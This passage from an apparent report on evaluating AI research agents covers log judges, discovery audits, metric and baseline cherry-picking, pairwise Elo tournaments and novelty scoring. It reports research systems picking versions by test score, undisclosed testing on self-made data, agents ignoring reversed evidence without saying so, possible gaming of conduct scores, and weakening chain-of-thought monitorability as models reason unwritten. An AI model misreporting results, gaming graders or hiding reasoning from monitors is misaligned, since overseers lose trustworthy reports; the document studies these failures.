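The judge is fairly consistent when scoring evidence and experiments. But two runs by the same agent differ almost as much as runs by different models, except on the experiment score, so a single run is weak evidence of which model works more carefully.

### What the logs showed

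Agents were poor judges of their own results. When an agent in the speedrun judged a result to be an improvement, the result had really beaten the run's previous best only 16% of the time. In chip design the figure was 29%, no better than the 31% for experiments where the agent gave no verdict. In the speedrun, rerunning the same configuration often changed the result more than a new idea did, and 60% of follow-up experiments built on a gain that was not real.

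On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. In chip design, the fourth and later attempts at an idea took up 36% of experiments but produced 10% of the gains. Most chip-design agents also stopped early, using a median of 19% of their time. These are correlations, and an agent that is doing well may test more new ideas simply because it has more worth trying.

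### Did the answer come from the evidence?

An agent's log can look sound even if the agent already knew the answer. Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that no grader can rule out prior knowledge from a single run, because two agents could leave identical logs and still respond differently if the data changed. Ruling it out requires changing the data and running the agent again.

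One study tested Claude agents on 18 biology questions about gene activity in individual cells. Each question came with the original data, a version with the relevant evidence removed and a version with it reversed. The agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data, but they also got 83% right with no data at all. In only 41% of cases did the agent answer correctly with the original data, respond to the removal of the evidence and follow the evidence when it was reversed.

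In one run, an agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the data and gave the textbook answer anyway. Distrusting data that contradict known biology can be reasonable, but most agents that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. When Zhang and Li replaced gene names with codes in ten tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Model judges given the log and the original answer key usually scored agents that ignored reversed evidence above those that followed it.

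### The Discovery Certification Protocol

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, use a similar idea to ask whether a research result depended on the research. Their Discovery Certification Protocol has three tests:

1. **Usefulness.** The result must beat a baseline on hidden data by a margin fixed in advance.
2. **Recovery.** Fresh agents get the same model, budget and starting information, along with any web pages the first agent read. They do not get its history or any new measurements. If one of them matches the result by any valid method, the claim of discovery fails.
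3. **Feedback.** Pairs of fresh agents continue from the same saved point. One agent in each pair receives real measurements and the other receives uninformative messages. The experiments mattered if real measurements lead to clearly more successes.

The recovery test can only put a limit on the chance p that a fresh agent succeeds. The chance that n agents all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to an accepted error rate α gives:

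upper limit on p = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 96 failures and α = 0.01, the limit is 1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 4.7%.

| Task | Recoveries without new measurements | Matches with real feedback | Matches with uninformative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a database | 0 of 96 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Simulated catalyst | 0 of 96 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Yacht data | 0 of 96 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Radar data | 0 of 96 | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

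The database and catalyst results passed all three tests. In the yacht and radar tasks, which used real datasets, agents measured eight of 16 versions of a data-analysis program and then had to predict how all 16 would perform. Both results passed the recovery test, but the feedback test was inconclusive, partly because the gains were not reliably above the required margin. In a fifth task, packing items under several limits, a fresh agent without feedback scored 0.9363 against the original agent's 0.9349, so the original result did not count as a discovery.

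Passing was easier than it looks because, in the yacht and radar tasks, the evaluator copied the eight measurements straight into the agent's final answer, so agents without measurements started far behind. On the yacht data, this raised the score from 0 to 0.30 before the agent predicted anything, and the agent's predictions brought it to 0.77. An audit of 96 attempts would also have a 38% chance of missing a route that works 1% of the time.

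The protocol requires a numerical score, so it cannot audit a finding that is an explanation. It is cheap for small tasks, at about $61 for the whole database audit, but 96 attempts at the shadow evaluations' maximum budget would cost $288,000. Passing also does not show that a result is new to the world, which Ning and colleagues leave to a separate literature review.

### Can a log be trusted?

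Long logs are too much for people to read, so models have to read them. Shi and colleagues needed a median of 652 judge calls per run. Kirgis and colleagues argue that finding a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the work the log records, so a model can be a competent reader even if it is an unreliable agent. They recommend comparing the model's labels with human labels on logs that weren't used to write the rubric.

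There are also several good ways to do research. Shi and colleagues treat stating a hypothesis first as a matter of style, not quality, because exploring first and interpreting later is a legitimate approach. GPT-5.5 stated 43% of its ideas before testing them, and Claude Opus 5 only 2%. But a check counts toward the experiment score only if it bears on something the agent wrote down, so the score still depends partly on style.

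Training agents on conduct scores could teach them to look careful. Shi and colleagues designed defences against five tricks, including admitting errors without changing the work, but the agents they graded did not know about the scores. An agent could probably still earn credit by predicting something obvious and confirming it with a quick check.

What agents write is also becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called models' written reasoning a promising but fragile way to oversee them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems in the institute's tests that would take a strong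 competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes.

An agent that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could form and reject a hypothesis without recording either step. Claude Opus 5 had the highest evidence score on PostTrainBench (0.78) but the lowest experiment score (0.08) because its logs omit its reasoning. The grader cannot tell whether it reasoned carefully or not at all.

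Designers could require agents to write more down. The system in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) makes an agent record every hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and change of belief. Agents that only had to plan their work never recorded a change of belief. Timestamps would stop an agent from backdating an entry, but it could still write one that had no influence on its decision. Graders can avoid that problem by counting what the agent ran, or by changing the evidence and running the agent again.

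## What happens when agents choose their own metrics and baselines?

An agent can log its work completely and honestly and still reach an overly favorable conclusion, because it chose the metric and the baseline. Designers of an open-ended task can't make those choices in advance, as they would for a fixed-metric task, because the right measurement depends on the explanation the agent is testing.

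Suppose an agent is asked why language models miss facts in the middle of long texts. To test whether the training data is responsible, it has to compare models trained on different data, and to test whether document length is responsible, it has to vary the length. If the designers fixed accuracy by position as the metric, they would rule out most of the possible answers before the agent started.

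### Six ways to look better

Suppose that an agent tests the program that moves promising documents to the front, and that the program is really no better than the best existing fix. Each of these choices could still make it look like an improvement:

| Choice | A flattering version |
|---|---|
| Metric | Score the answers in several ways and report the one that rose |
| Dataset | Test with ten documents instead of twenty, or on questions the agent wrote itself |
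| Baseline | Compare with the original order and leave out the best existing fix |
| Tuning | Try 20 settings for the program and one for the baseline |
| Seeds | Run eight and report the best five |
| Stopping | Add seeds until the difference is significant, then stop |

None of these requires bad faith. The agent may have a plausible reason for every choice, and every number in its paper may match a log. In the shadow evaluations, the TabPFN alarm did much better on artificial changes to the data than on real ones, so a paper that reported only the results on artificial changes would have been accurate but misleading. Some agents in the Society study built their own testbeds, and Zhang and colleagues noted older baselines in ResearchArena papers.

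### How much luck can add

When a method has no effect, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. One metric therefore has a 95% chance of giving no false alarm, and ten independent metrics have a 0.95¹⁰ chance, or about 60%, of all giving none. The chance that at least one looks significant is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Half of the false alarms would count against the new method. If the agent reports only those that favour the method, the chance of reporting at least one is 1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single metric chosen in advance.

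Five metrics on four datasets make 20 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%. The actual risk is usually lower, because scores from different metrics on the same answers tend to rise and fall together.

Stopping early has a similar effect. An agent that tests after each of five equal batches of seeds and stops as soon as the difference is significant raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

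Tuning a new method more than its baseline can produce an apparent gain where none exists. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point across settings, the best of 20 settings will score about 1.9 points above the average. An agent that tries 20 settings for its own method and runs the baseline once will report a gain of about 1.9 points, even if the two methods are equally good.

A stricter threshold corrects for trying several metrics. Testing each of the ten at 0.5% brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 4.9%, but it takes more computing. In the earlier example of a 1-point effect with a 1-point spread, the agent would need 27 seeds per arm instead of 16. The correction works only if the agent counts every comparison it made, including the ones it left out of the paper.

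### Do research systems flatter themselves?

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested this in *The more you automate, the less you see* on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, two systems that run a research project from idea to paper. They invented a task so that no model could have seen it in training. A program has to accept or reject rows of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". Each of four experiments isolated one choice the systems make. Both systems ran on models that are now more than a year old, so the measured rates are better evidence of how developers built these systems than of how current models behave.

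Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, which ranged from very easy to very hard. The datasets had random names that hid their difficulty, and their order was shuffled every time, but the systems could see the best existing score on each one, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it took the first four on the list. Without the scores, the figure was 80%.

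The AI Scientist-v2 named its datasets in only about a third of its research plans. When it didn't have the existing scores for the datasets, it spread its choices about evenly across five tiers of difficulty, with 18% in the easiest. When it had the scores, 47% of its choices were in the easiest tier. Choosing easier datasets would raise the accuracy in its paper, but it is a poor way to exaggerate progress, because a high existing score leaves little room for improvement.

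The researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so an agent that didn't peek at the test data could score at most about 80% or 70%. Agent Laboratory exceeded that limit in one of 20 runs, by one percentage point. The AI Scientist-v2 exceeded it in five of 20, with four scores between 97% and 100%.

The researchers found no peeking in any of these runs. The systems had tested on part of the data or on data they had made up, and the papers did not always disclose this. The ceiling could also miss some peeking. Seven of Agent Laboratory's runs scored below 54% on a two-way choice, so peeking could have raised those scores substantially without exceeding the ceiling.

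The researchers gave the systems two equally valid ways to weight accuracy and corrupted the test labels so that one produced a lower score. A system that chose its metric based on the results would report only the higher score.

Agent Laboratory's choice of metric mostly followed the order in the instructions. When the shape-weighted metric was listed first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, whether or not it was the higher score. When the colour-weighted metric was listed first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs and dropped the lower one in the other three, but three runs are too few to show a pattern. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither metric in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead, including some it had devised itself. The researchers saw no evidence of deliberate misuse, but arbitrary choices of metric still make results hard to compare.

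**Choosing which result to report.** Both systems run many versions of an experiment, and a model picks the one to carry forward. The researchers collected 20 projects with five versions each, ranked on training and validation data (the data a researcher may use to make choices). They then swapped only the test scores, so that the version ranked worst had the best test score. A model that ignored the test scores would pick the same versions as before. The table shows how often the model picked each version in 200 trials per column.

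| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, swapped | The AI Scientist-v2, original | The AI Scientist-v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

This is the study's strongest result, because only the test scores changed. In real projects the two kinds of score usually agree, so the harm is smaller. The harm grows when a system compares many versions of nearly equal quality, because chance differences on the test set determine which one reaches the paper. Developers could fix this fault by hiding the test scores from the selector.

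### The streetlight effect

Du and Chung built Station's Supervisor to counter the streetlight effect, the drift towards easier questions. The name comes from an old joke about a man who loses his keys in a park and looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. Statistical corrections can't detect this drift, because the agent's result may be a sound answer to a different question.

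An agent asked why models miss facts in the middle of long texts might plot accuracy against position for ten more models. That experiment is easy to run and produces a clear curve, but it redescribes the problem without explaining it. Station's agents did something similar on the memory question, even with the Supervisor in place. Ding and colleagues cite critics who list biased problem selection among the reasons today's agents are not built for autonomous discovery.

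Human researchers also favour questions they can measure, and an easy first experiment is often sensible. To tell a sensible experiment from one chosen only because it was easy to measure, a grader can ask which result would have changed the agent's answer. If the agent would have reached the same conclusion whatever the shape of the ten new curves, they were not evidence about the cause.

### Objective collapse

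A May 2026 critique of automated research describes a more general failure called objective collapse, in which a system replaces the several aims that scientific work usually has with a single proxy number. A fix for the position problem, for example, should raise accuracy, work on other models, need little compute and not make answers worse elsewhere.

Systems can now go from an idea to experiments, a paper and an assessment of that paper without outside help. The critique argues that completing this loop should not be mistaken for scientific standing. The system's own evaluation can also replace independent validation, and a benchmark score or a document formatted like a paper can replace criticism and use by other researchers. The critique draws on more than 100 papers and code repositories and an audit of 21 systems. It treats all three substitutions as design choices that developers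 can correct by automating the work without letting the system control what counts as evidence.

The selection experiment is a small example of the first collapse. The AI Scientist-v2's selector had access to each version's plan, code and scores, yet almost half the time it chose the version whose only advantage was its test score. On validation, Ding and colleagues found nine systems that closed the research loop without people. Only one had an external check inside the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

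A single metric is sometimes enough. In a training-speed contest, for example, the aim is to use fewer steps. Each added metric is also another chance for a false positive. A reasonable compromise is to name one metric in advance that can support the claim and let the others count only against it. If that metric were accuracy, a fix that raised accuracy but tripled the running time would lose credit, and a fix that failed on accuracy could not make up for it with another score.

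### Grading on a test the agent never sees

Designers can let the agent choose its own metric and then grade the result with a different one. FrontierML, which the start-up Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, does this for 25 open machine learning problems, such as training language models without backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), each agent has 12 hours in a virtual laboratory with H100 GPUs, tools for making synthetic data, and collections of papers and datasets. It must devise its own experiments and measures of progress and decide how far to trust them, without seeing the grading criteria. At the end, it submits a model or method, which the designers test with a reserved evaluation.

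None of the five models tested reached the high-performance level on any of the 25 problems. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with a normalised average of 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Radar Digital doesn't report what 0 and 1 stand for, so 0.523 doesn't necessarily mean half of what an expert would achieve. A low score could mean that the agent chose a poor metric, or chose a good one but failed to improve on it. Comparing each agent's own estimate of its result with the reserved score would help distinguish these cases.

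Synthetic Sciences also has a product to promote. The company builds AI co-scientists, according to YesPress' *Synthetic Sciences* (2026), and FrontierML's agents work in its laboratory software. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of FrontierML's problems with full records of what the agents did, so outsiders can check at least those. An unrelated benchmark from Induction Labs, also called FrontierML, has 21 tasks and gives agents a budget of $10, $50 or $200, as EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports. Scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

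AutoResearchExam, a set of 29 tasks from Bespoke Labs, gives agents 24 hours to raise a validation score they can see, while the grader tracks a hidden test score. The hidden score separates real progress from overfitting, but the agents do not have to decide what to measure.

A hidden test prevents inflated scores only if the agent can submit to it just a few times. On 1,000 questions with accuracy near 50%, scores have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points from chance alone. If an agent could submit ten equally good methods with independent errors and keep the highest score, that score would be about 2.4 points too high on average.

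This remedy takes away the most openness, because the designers must know beforehand what kind of result the agent will submit and how to score it. They can do this for a better training method, but not for an explanation of why models miss facts in the middle of a long input, unless they turn the explanation into predictions that they can check.

### Remedies that leave more to the agent

Fixed baselines restrict the agent less. The designers supply tuned versions of existing methods and require every paper to include them. This prevents weak comparisons and uneven tuning of the baseline, but the agent can still choose a flattering dataset or metric. It also assumes that the designers know which methods are relevant, which is difficult if the agent picks its own question. Supplied code can also steer the agent, as LoRA did in ResearchGym. Letting the agent add other baselines to the required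 ones preserves more openness.

With a registered plan, the agent chooses its own metric, datasets, baselines, number of seeds and stopping rule, but it must record them before seeing any results, and the software then locks the entry. Strict registration would prevent the agent from following up surprising results, which is often how discoveries happen. Designers can avoid this by letting the agent explore freely first and then register a plan for a final experiment on fresh data, though that experiment uses part of the budget.

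Registering metrics and baselines in advance does not ensure that they are good choices. Agent Laboratory settled on the first metric in its instructions while it was still planning, so a registered plan would have included that arbitrary choice. An agent could also run the experiment first and register its plan afterwards, unless the designers log every run.

Graders can instead wait until the agent has finished, then test its method or claim on datasets and against baselines they choose themselves. Du and Chung did this with Station's change to an image-reading model, and most of the gain disappeared on new examples. This approach doesn't restrict the agent while it works, but the grader needs working code, computing power and enough knowledge to choose fair comparisons. If the grader's choices are unusual, a sound method can fail because it was built for a different purpose, so the agent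 should be able to state where its claim applies.

Requiring full logs and code leaves the research just as open-ended and makes the other remedies easier to enforce. The Carnegie Mellon researchers measured the benefit with an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault, and planted some of the faults by hand. With only the paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, and the share of selective reporting it caught rose from 32% to 67%. It also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, so a person still needs to check what such an auditor flags.

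## Can research outputs be ranked in pairs?

When agents choose their own metrics, the numbers in their papers can't be compared directly. One paper on the position problem might report an accuracy gain, and another might trace the problem to the training data. A judge can still read both and decide which is the better research. A pairwise tournament turns many such decisions into a ranking.

### Why a comparison can be easier than a score

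To give a paper a 6, a judge needs a fixed idea of what a 6 looks like, and some judges are stricter than others. In ResearchArena, for example, Codex was stricter than Kimi Code. If each judge only had to pick the better of two papers, this difference would cancel out, because a judge's strictness applies to both papers.

Comparisons also force a judge to make distinctions. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 232 ICLR 2025 submissions from 1 to 10 using only their titles and abstracts. The human reviewers' averages for these papers covered the whole scale. The model put 97% of them between 6 and 8, and 87 papers tied for its highest score.

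### How a tournament works

1. **Anonymise.** The designers remove the names of authors and systems. *ReviewerToo* (2025), which ranks peer reviews this way, also standardises the formatting so that the judge can't guess the source from the style.
2. **Pair.** A pool of 1,000 papers contains 499,500 possible pairs, so designers judge only a sample. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) ran 40 rounds of random pairings among 1,000 conference submissions. That made 20,000 comparisons and cost about $120 with GPT-5-mini as the judge.
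3. **Judge in both orders.** The judge sees each pair twice, with the papers swapped the second time. If its two verdicts conflict, the result is a tie.
4. **Update the ratings.** Winners gain points and losers lose them.
5. **Repeat** until more comparisons barely change the ranking.

### The Elo formula

The usual rating method comes from chess. If papers A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is:

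E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the comparison, A's new rating is:

R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. K sets how far one result can move a rating, and 32 is a common choice.

If A has 1600 points and B has 1500, then E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64, so A should win 64% of the time. A win adds 32 × (1 − 0.64) = 11.5 points to A's rating and takes the same number from B's. A loss would lower A's rating by 20.5 points, because it is less likely than a win, and a tie would lower it by 4.5 points.

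The order of results affects Elo ratings. Suppose two papers start at 1500, and each beats the other once. The first winner moves to 1516 and its rival to 1484. The rival's later win counts as a mild upset, so it gains 17.5 points and finishes about 3 points ahead despite the equal record.

The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by fitting all the results at once. It gives each paper a strength p, and the chance that A beats B is p_A / (p_A + p_B). Defining a paper's rating as 400 × log₁₀(p) gives the Elo expectation above. If A leads by 100 points, it is 1.78 times as strong as B, and its chance of beating B is 1.78 / 2.78, which is again 64%.

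Both methods need many comparisons. If two equally good papers are compared ten times, a given paper will win at least seven comparisons 17% of the time, and a 7–3 record would suggest a 147-point lead. Sequential Elo ratings can also adjust too slowly to reflect match results. In a small tournament in *AInstein* (2025), human-written abstracts won 17 of 18 matches but finished only 68 points above the best AI system.

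### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist proposes research hypotheses, mostly in biomedicine, and ranks them in a tournament to guide its further work. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a ranking agent that starts each hypothesis at 1200 points. The agent compares leading hypotheses with each other through simulated debates of several turns, and weaker ones through a single quick comparison. Other agents refine and combine the leaders, and every new version enters the tournament too.

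Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from later in a run had higher ratings. To test whether the ratings track correctness, the team used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This supports using the ratings for questions with settled answers, but a new hypothesis doesn't have a settled answer to check against.

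For 15 goals, biomedical experts added their own best guesses to the tournament, and the co-scientist's hypotheses eventually outranked the experts' guesses. But Gemini models wrote the co-scientist's hypotheses and also judged the tournament. One agent also passed recurring criticisms from the tournament to the agents that wrote new hypotheses, so later hypotheses may have ranked higher partly because they were adapted to the judge. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the rating is not independent ground truth.

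Human experts gave weaker support. On 11 of the goals, they ranked the outputs of four AI systems without knowing which was which. The co-scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 each system would average if all four were equally good.

The team also ran laboratory tests on five drugs that cancer specialists picked from the co-scientist's 30 top-ranked ideas for treating a type of leukaemia. Three of them inhibited the cancer cells. This shows that the list contained good candidates, but not that the tournament had ranked them correctly, because there were no matching tests of low-ranked ideas.

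### Experts comparing literature reviews

In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 researchers who had written AI papers to judge literature reviews on topics they knew. Each judge saw two anonymous reviews side by side and could answer "A", "B", "tie" or "both bad" on five criteria, including coverage, structure and overall usefulness.

After about 3,000 judgments, the human drafts ranked first on all five. AI systems won 208 (23.0%) of the 904 comparisons that produced a winner against a human draft.

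The best AI system, GPT-5.2, was rated 220 points behind the human drafts on overall usefulness, which predicts a 22% win rate. The next system's rating predicts only 10%, and the other seven are lower still. The AI systems' combined win rate of 23.0% is therefore surprisingly high. Either GPT-5.2 played most of the matches or the ratings exaggerate the gaps.

Zhao and colleagues then gave 500 of the comparisons to an AI judge, Qwen3-235B, which reversed the result. It rated the human drafts at 310 and GPT-5.2 at 2490, which implies that a human draft would win about one in 280,000 comparisons. A second AI judge agreed with Qwen on overall usefulness about 75% of the time, so AI judges can agree because they share a bias.

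Showing Qwen examples of expert verdicts on similar reviews raised the correlation between its ranking of the systems and the experts' ranking from 0.47 to 0.79. GPT-5.4 reached 0.77 without the examples and 0.95 with them. These figures cover only literature reviews, which contain no experiments for a judge to check.

### Tournaments of complete papers

Comparisons of complete AI-written machine learning papers often leave out human-written papers. *YouRA* (2026) compared its own system's papers with those of two rival systems, making 120 comparisons against each and showing the papers in both orders. Its system had 72 wins, 33 ties and 15 losses against MLR-Agent, and 55 wins, 38 ties and 27 losses against The AI Scientist-v2.

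If ties count as half a win, those records correspond to leads of about 179 and 83 points. They also imply that The AI Scientist-v2 is about 97 points better than MLR-Agent, but that inference is shaky because the two judges in MLR-Bench disagreed about which system was better.

In *PaperOrchestra* (2026), eleven AI researchers made 180 side-by-side comparisons of machine learning papers, and the human originals came out ahead. The AI system only wrote up research material that the designers had supplied, so the comparison tests writing, not research ability.

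The closest example to a full tournament comes from economics, where the APE project at the University of Zurich entered 912 AI-generated papers alongside 43 human papers from two leading journals. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reports that the human papers won 82.9% of their matches against AI papers, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the judge.

According to the Big Muddy blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), the project's home page listed a 3.5% win rate for the AI papers in February 2026. The judge was then a different model, Gemini 3 Flash. The win rate's rise to about 17% by April may reflect better papers, the change of judge or both.

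### Do comparisons rank papers better than scores?

Comparing papers in pairs spreads out their ratings but doesn't clearly rank them better. In Huang and Zhou's test on 232 papers, the correlation with the human reviewers' ranking was 0.42 for plain scores and 0.41 for Elo ratings.

The two methods differed in their accept-or-reject decisions. With a threshold of 6, plain scoring rejected 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4%. Part of that gain comes from how Huang and Zhou stretched the Elo ratings to fill the scale from 1 to 10.

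They then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions, setting the thresholds so that each method rejected the same share as the reviewers did. Plain scoring now made slightly better decisions than Elo and used about a quarter as many model calls.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, but results with newer models were similar. In *Kurate Paper Rankings*, Oderbolz and Hafner (2026) tested a commercial ranking service that uses GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. On 3,854 ICLR 2026 submissions, rankings from 30 comparisons per paper had a correlation of 0.50–0.55 with the human rankings, compared with 0.65–0.71 for single scores and 0.56–0.68 for one human reviewer. The single scores used steps of 0.1, which may have prevented the pile-up that Huang and Zhou saw.

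In *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang et al., 2025), pairwise comparisons were better than ratings at finding papers that other researchers went on to cite. But the selected papers covered less novel topics and came from a less balanced mix of institutions. The method also failed when each paper had too few comparisons.

### What a rating leaves out

Ratings are relative, so adding 500 points to every paper's rating would not change any predicted outcome. A rating of 1700 shows only how a paper compares with the others in its pool, which may all be poor, and it can change as new papers enter.

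**Preferences can be circular.** A judge might prefer paper A to B for its stronger controls, B to C for its more original question, and C to A for its larger experiment. Each paper then has one win and one loss, so all three get the same rating. The rating model gives each paper a 50% chance of winning any pairing, although the judge would give the same verdict every time. Huang and Zhou cite evidence that language models have circular preferences.

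Model judges favor longer, more polished papers in pairwise comparisons, as they do in scoring. Swapping the order of the papers corrects for a preference for whichever comes first, but not for the bias toward length or polish.

**Different topics share one scale.** It's hard to say whether a study of hardware noise is better than a study of long texts. Restricting comparisons to papers on the same topic made almost no difference in Oderbolz and Hafner's test. However, they used the conference's own decisions as the standard, and those also put every topic on one scale.

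A ranking puts one paper first even when all of them are bad, for example because they all contain a leaked answer key. A "both bad" verdict records such cases, and *Ideation Arena* (2026) offers one to experts who compare research proposals. Elo can't use this verdict because every point one paper loses goes to the other, so designers have to report separately how often judges choose it.

### Human papers as anchors

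Designers can give the scale meaning by including human papers whose standing is already known. Suppose they add ten papers that a conference rejected, which average 1450 points, and ten that it accepted, which average 1550. An agent's paper that ends up at 1480 should beat a typical rejected paper 54% of the time and a typical accepted one 40% of the time.

*LigBench* (2026) rates each new research idea by comparing it in pairs with related papers from a set of 11,164 whose conference decisions are known. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses a similar method for tasks that people have already attempted. The evaluator that judges the agents' work also rejudges the old human submissions, which enter the same tournament.

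The anchors need to resemble the papers they are compared with. *Science or Slop?* (2026) matched each of 390 AI-written papers with a human-written paper that made the same kind of contribution on the same or a neighbouring problem, favouring papers of similar length. Each human paper had to date from 2024 or earlier, or a detector had to find almost no AI-written text in it, as evidence that a person wrote it.

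Anchors should also cover a range of quality. The APE project's human papers all come from leading journals, so the tournament can't show whether an AI paper would be good enough for a less selective journal.

Before rating agents, designers can check whether the judge ranks accepted human papers above rejected ones. A judge that barely separates the two groups, like the Stanford tool in ResearchArena, can't be used to tell where an agent's paper falls relative to them. The check should use papers newer than the judge's training data.

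## How do correctness, novelty and significance become one score?

A judge who picks the better of two papers weighs several qualities, usually without saying how much each one counted. Designers can instead score each quality separately and report the scores side by side. If they also want a ranking, they have to choose a rule for combining the scores, and that rule can decide which paper wins.

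Most grading schemes cover correctness, novelty and significance in some form. A paper is correct if its evidence supports its claims. It is novel if its question, method or finding differs from published work by more than the wording or the dataset. It is significant if it would change what other people do or believe.

Research on the position problem could have some of the qualities of correctness, novelty and significance without having all three. A careful re-measurement of the dip in the middle would be correct but not new. A claim that punctuation causes the dip, based on two runs, would be new but poorly supported. A sound new result about a model that nobody uses would hardly matter.

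Graders can check correctness from the agent's files by tracing numbers to logs or rerunning the code. The files help less in judging novelty, which depends on what other researchers have already published, and significance, which depends on what those researchers do next.

### Measuring novelty

A grader can start by searching the literature for the same idea. A match is strong evidence against novelty, but an empty search is only weak evidence for it, because an earlier paper may describe the same method in different words. In the shadow evaluations, it took a specialist to recognise the agent's alarm as a published method. Some automatic scores instead reward overlap with one published paper. *AlphaIdeaBench* points out that this penalises an agent for legitimate departures from it.

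In that benchmark, a model judge rates four kinds of novelty in a research proposal, each from 1 to 5. For the position problem, they might look like this:

- **Problem:** a failure that nobody has described, such as models missing facts in footnotes
- **Method:** a new training objective that removes the dip
- **Scenario:** a setting, such as live transcripts, in which existing fixes stop working and need a redesign
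- **Insight:** a new explanation of why the dip occurs

For method, a routine combination of standard parts scores 2, a solid incremental change scores 3, and a mechanism that experts would not find obvious scores 4. Eight scaffolds running the same model averaged between 2.87 and 3.95 for method, but they rarely changed the setting of the problem, and none averaged above 1.87 for scenario.

The judge was Gemini 3.7 Flash. On 600 conference papers, its ratings for problem and method were within one point of scores derived from reviewers' comments 94–97% of the time, but matched them exactly only 43–58% of the time. Agreement within one point is a lenient test here, because the derived scores averaged close to 3, and a judge that always answered 3 would be within a point of every 2, 3 and 4. Gemini had also derived those scores, so the check is not fully independent.

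A proposal can differ from every published paper and still be what most agents would suggest. Given the same survey on software tools, five of the eight scaffolds proposed a defence against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output). *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) addresses this by comparing the distribution of AI ideas with that of ideas in human papers, instead of rating ideas one at a time.

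### Novelty before and after the experiments

Expert ratings are the usual alternative to a search. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers each write one idea about prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 researchers rated them from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote them.

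The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant gap. The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 researchers thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the researchers placed their idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated on each topic were distinct.

Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and compared their verdicts on the best and worst ideas. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement by the same measure was 71.9% for papers submitted to ICLR 2024, which reviewers could judge by their results.

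Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether the ratings of ideas predicted the quality of the finished research. They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from the first study, 24 from the agent and 19 from people, without telling them the source. Each researcher spent about 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the papers and code blind.

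| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness (forecast, then measured) | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

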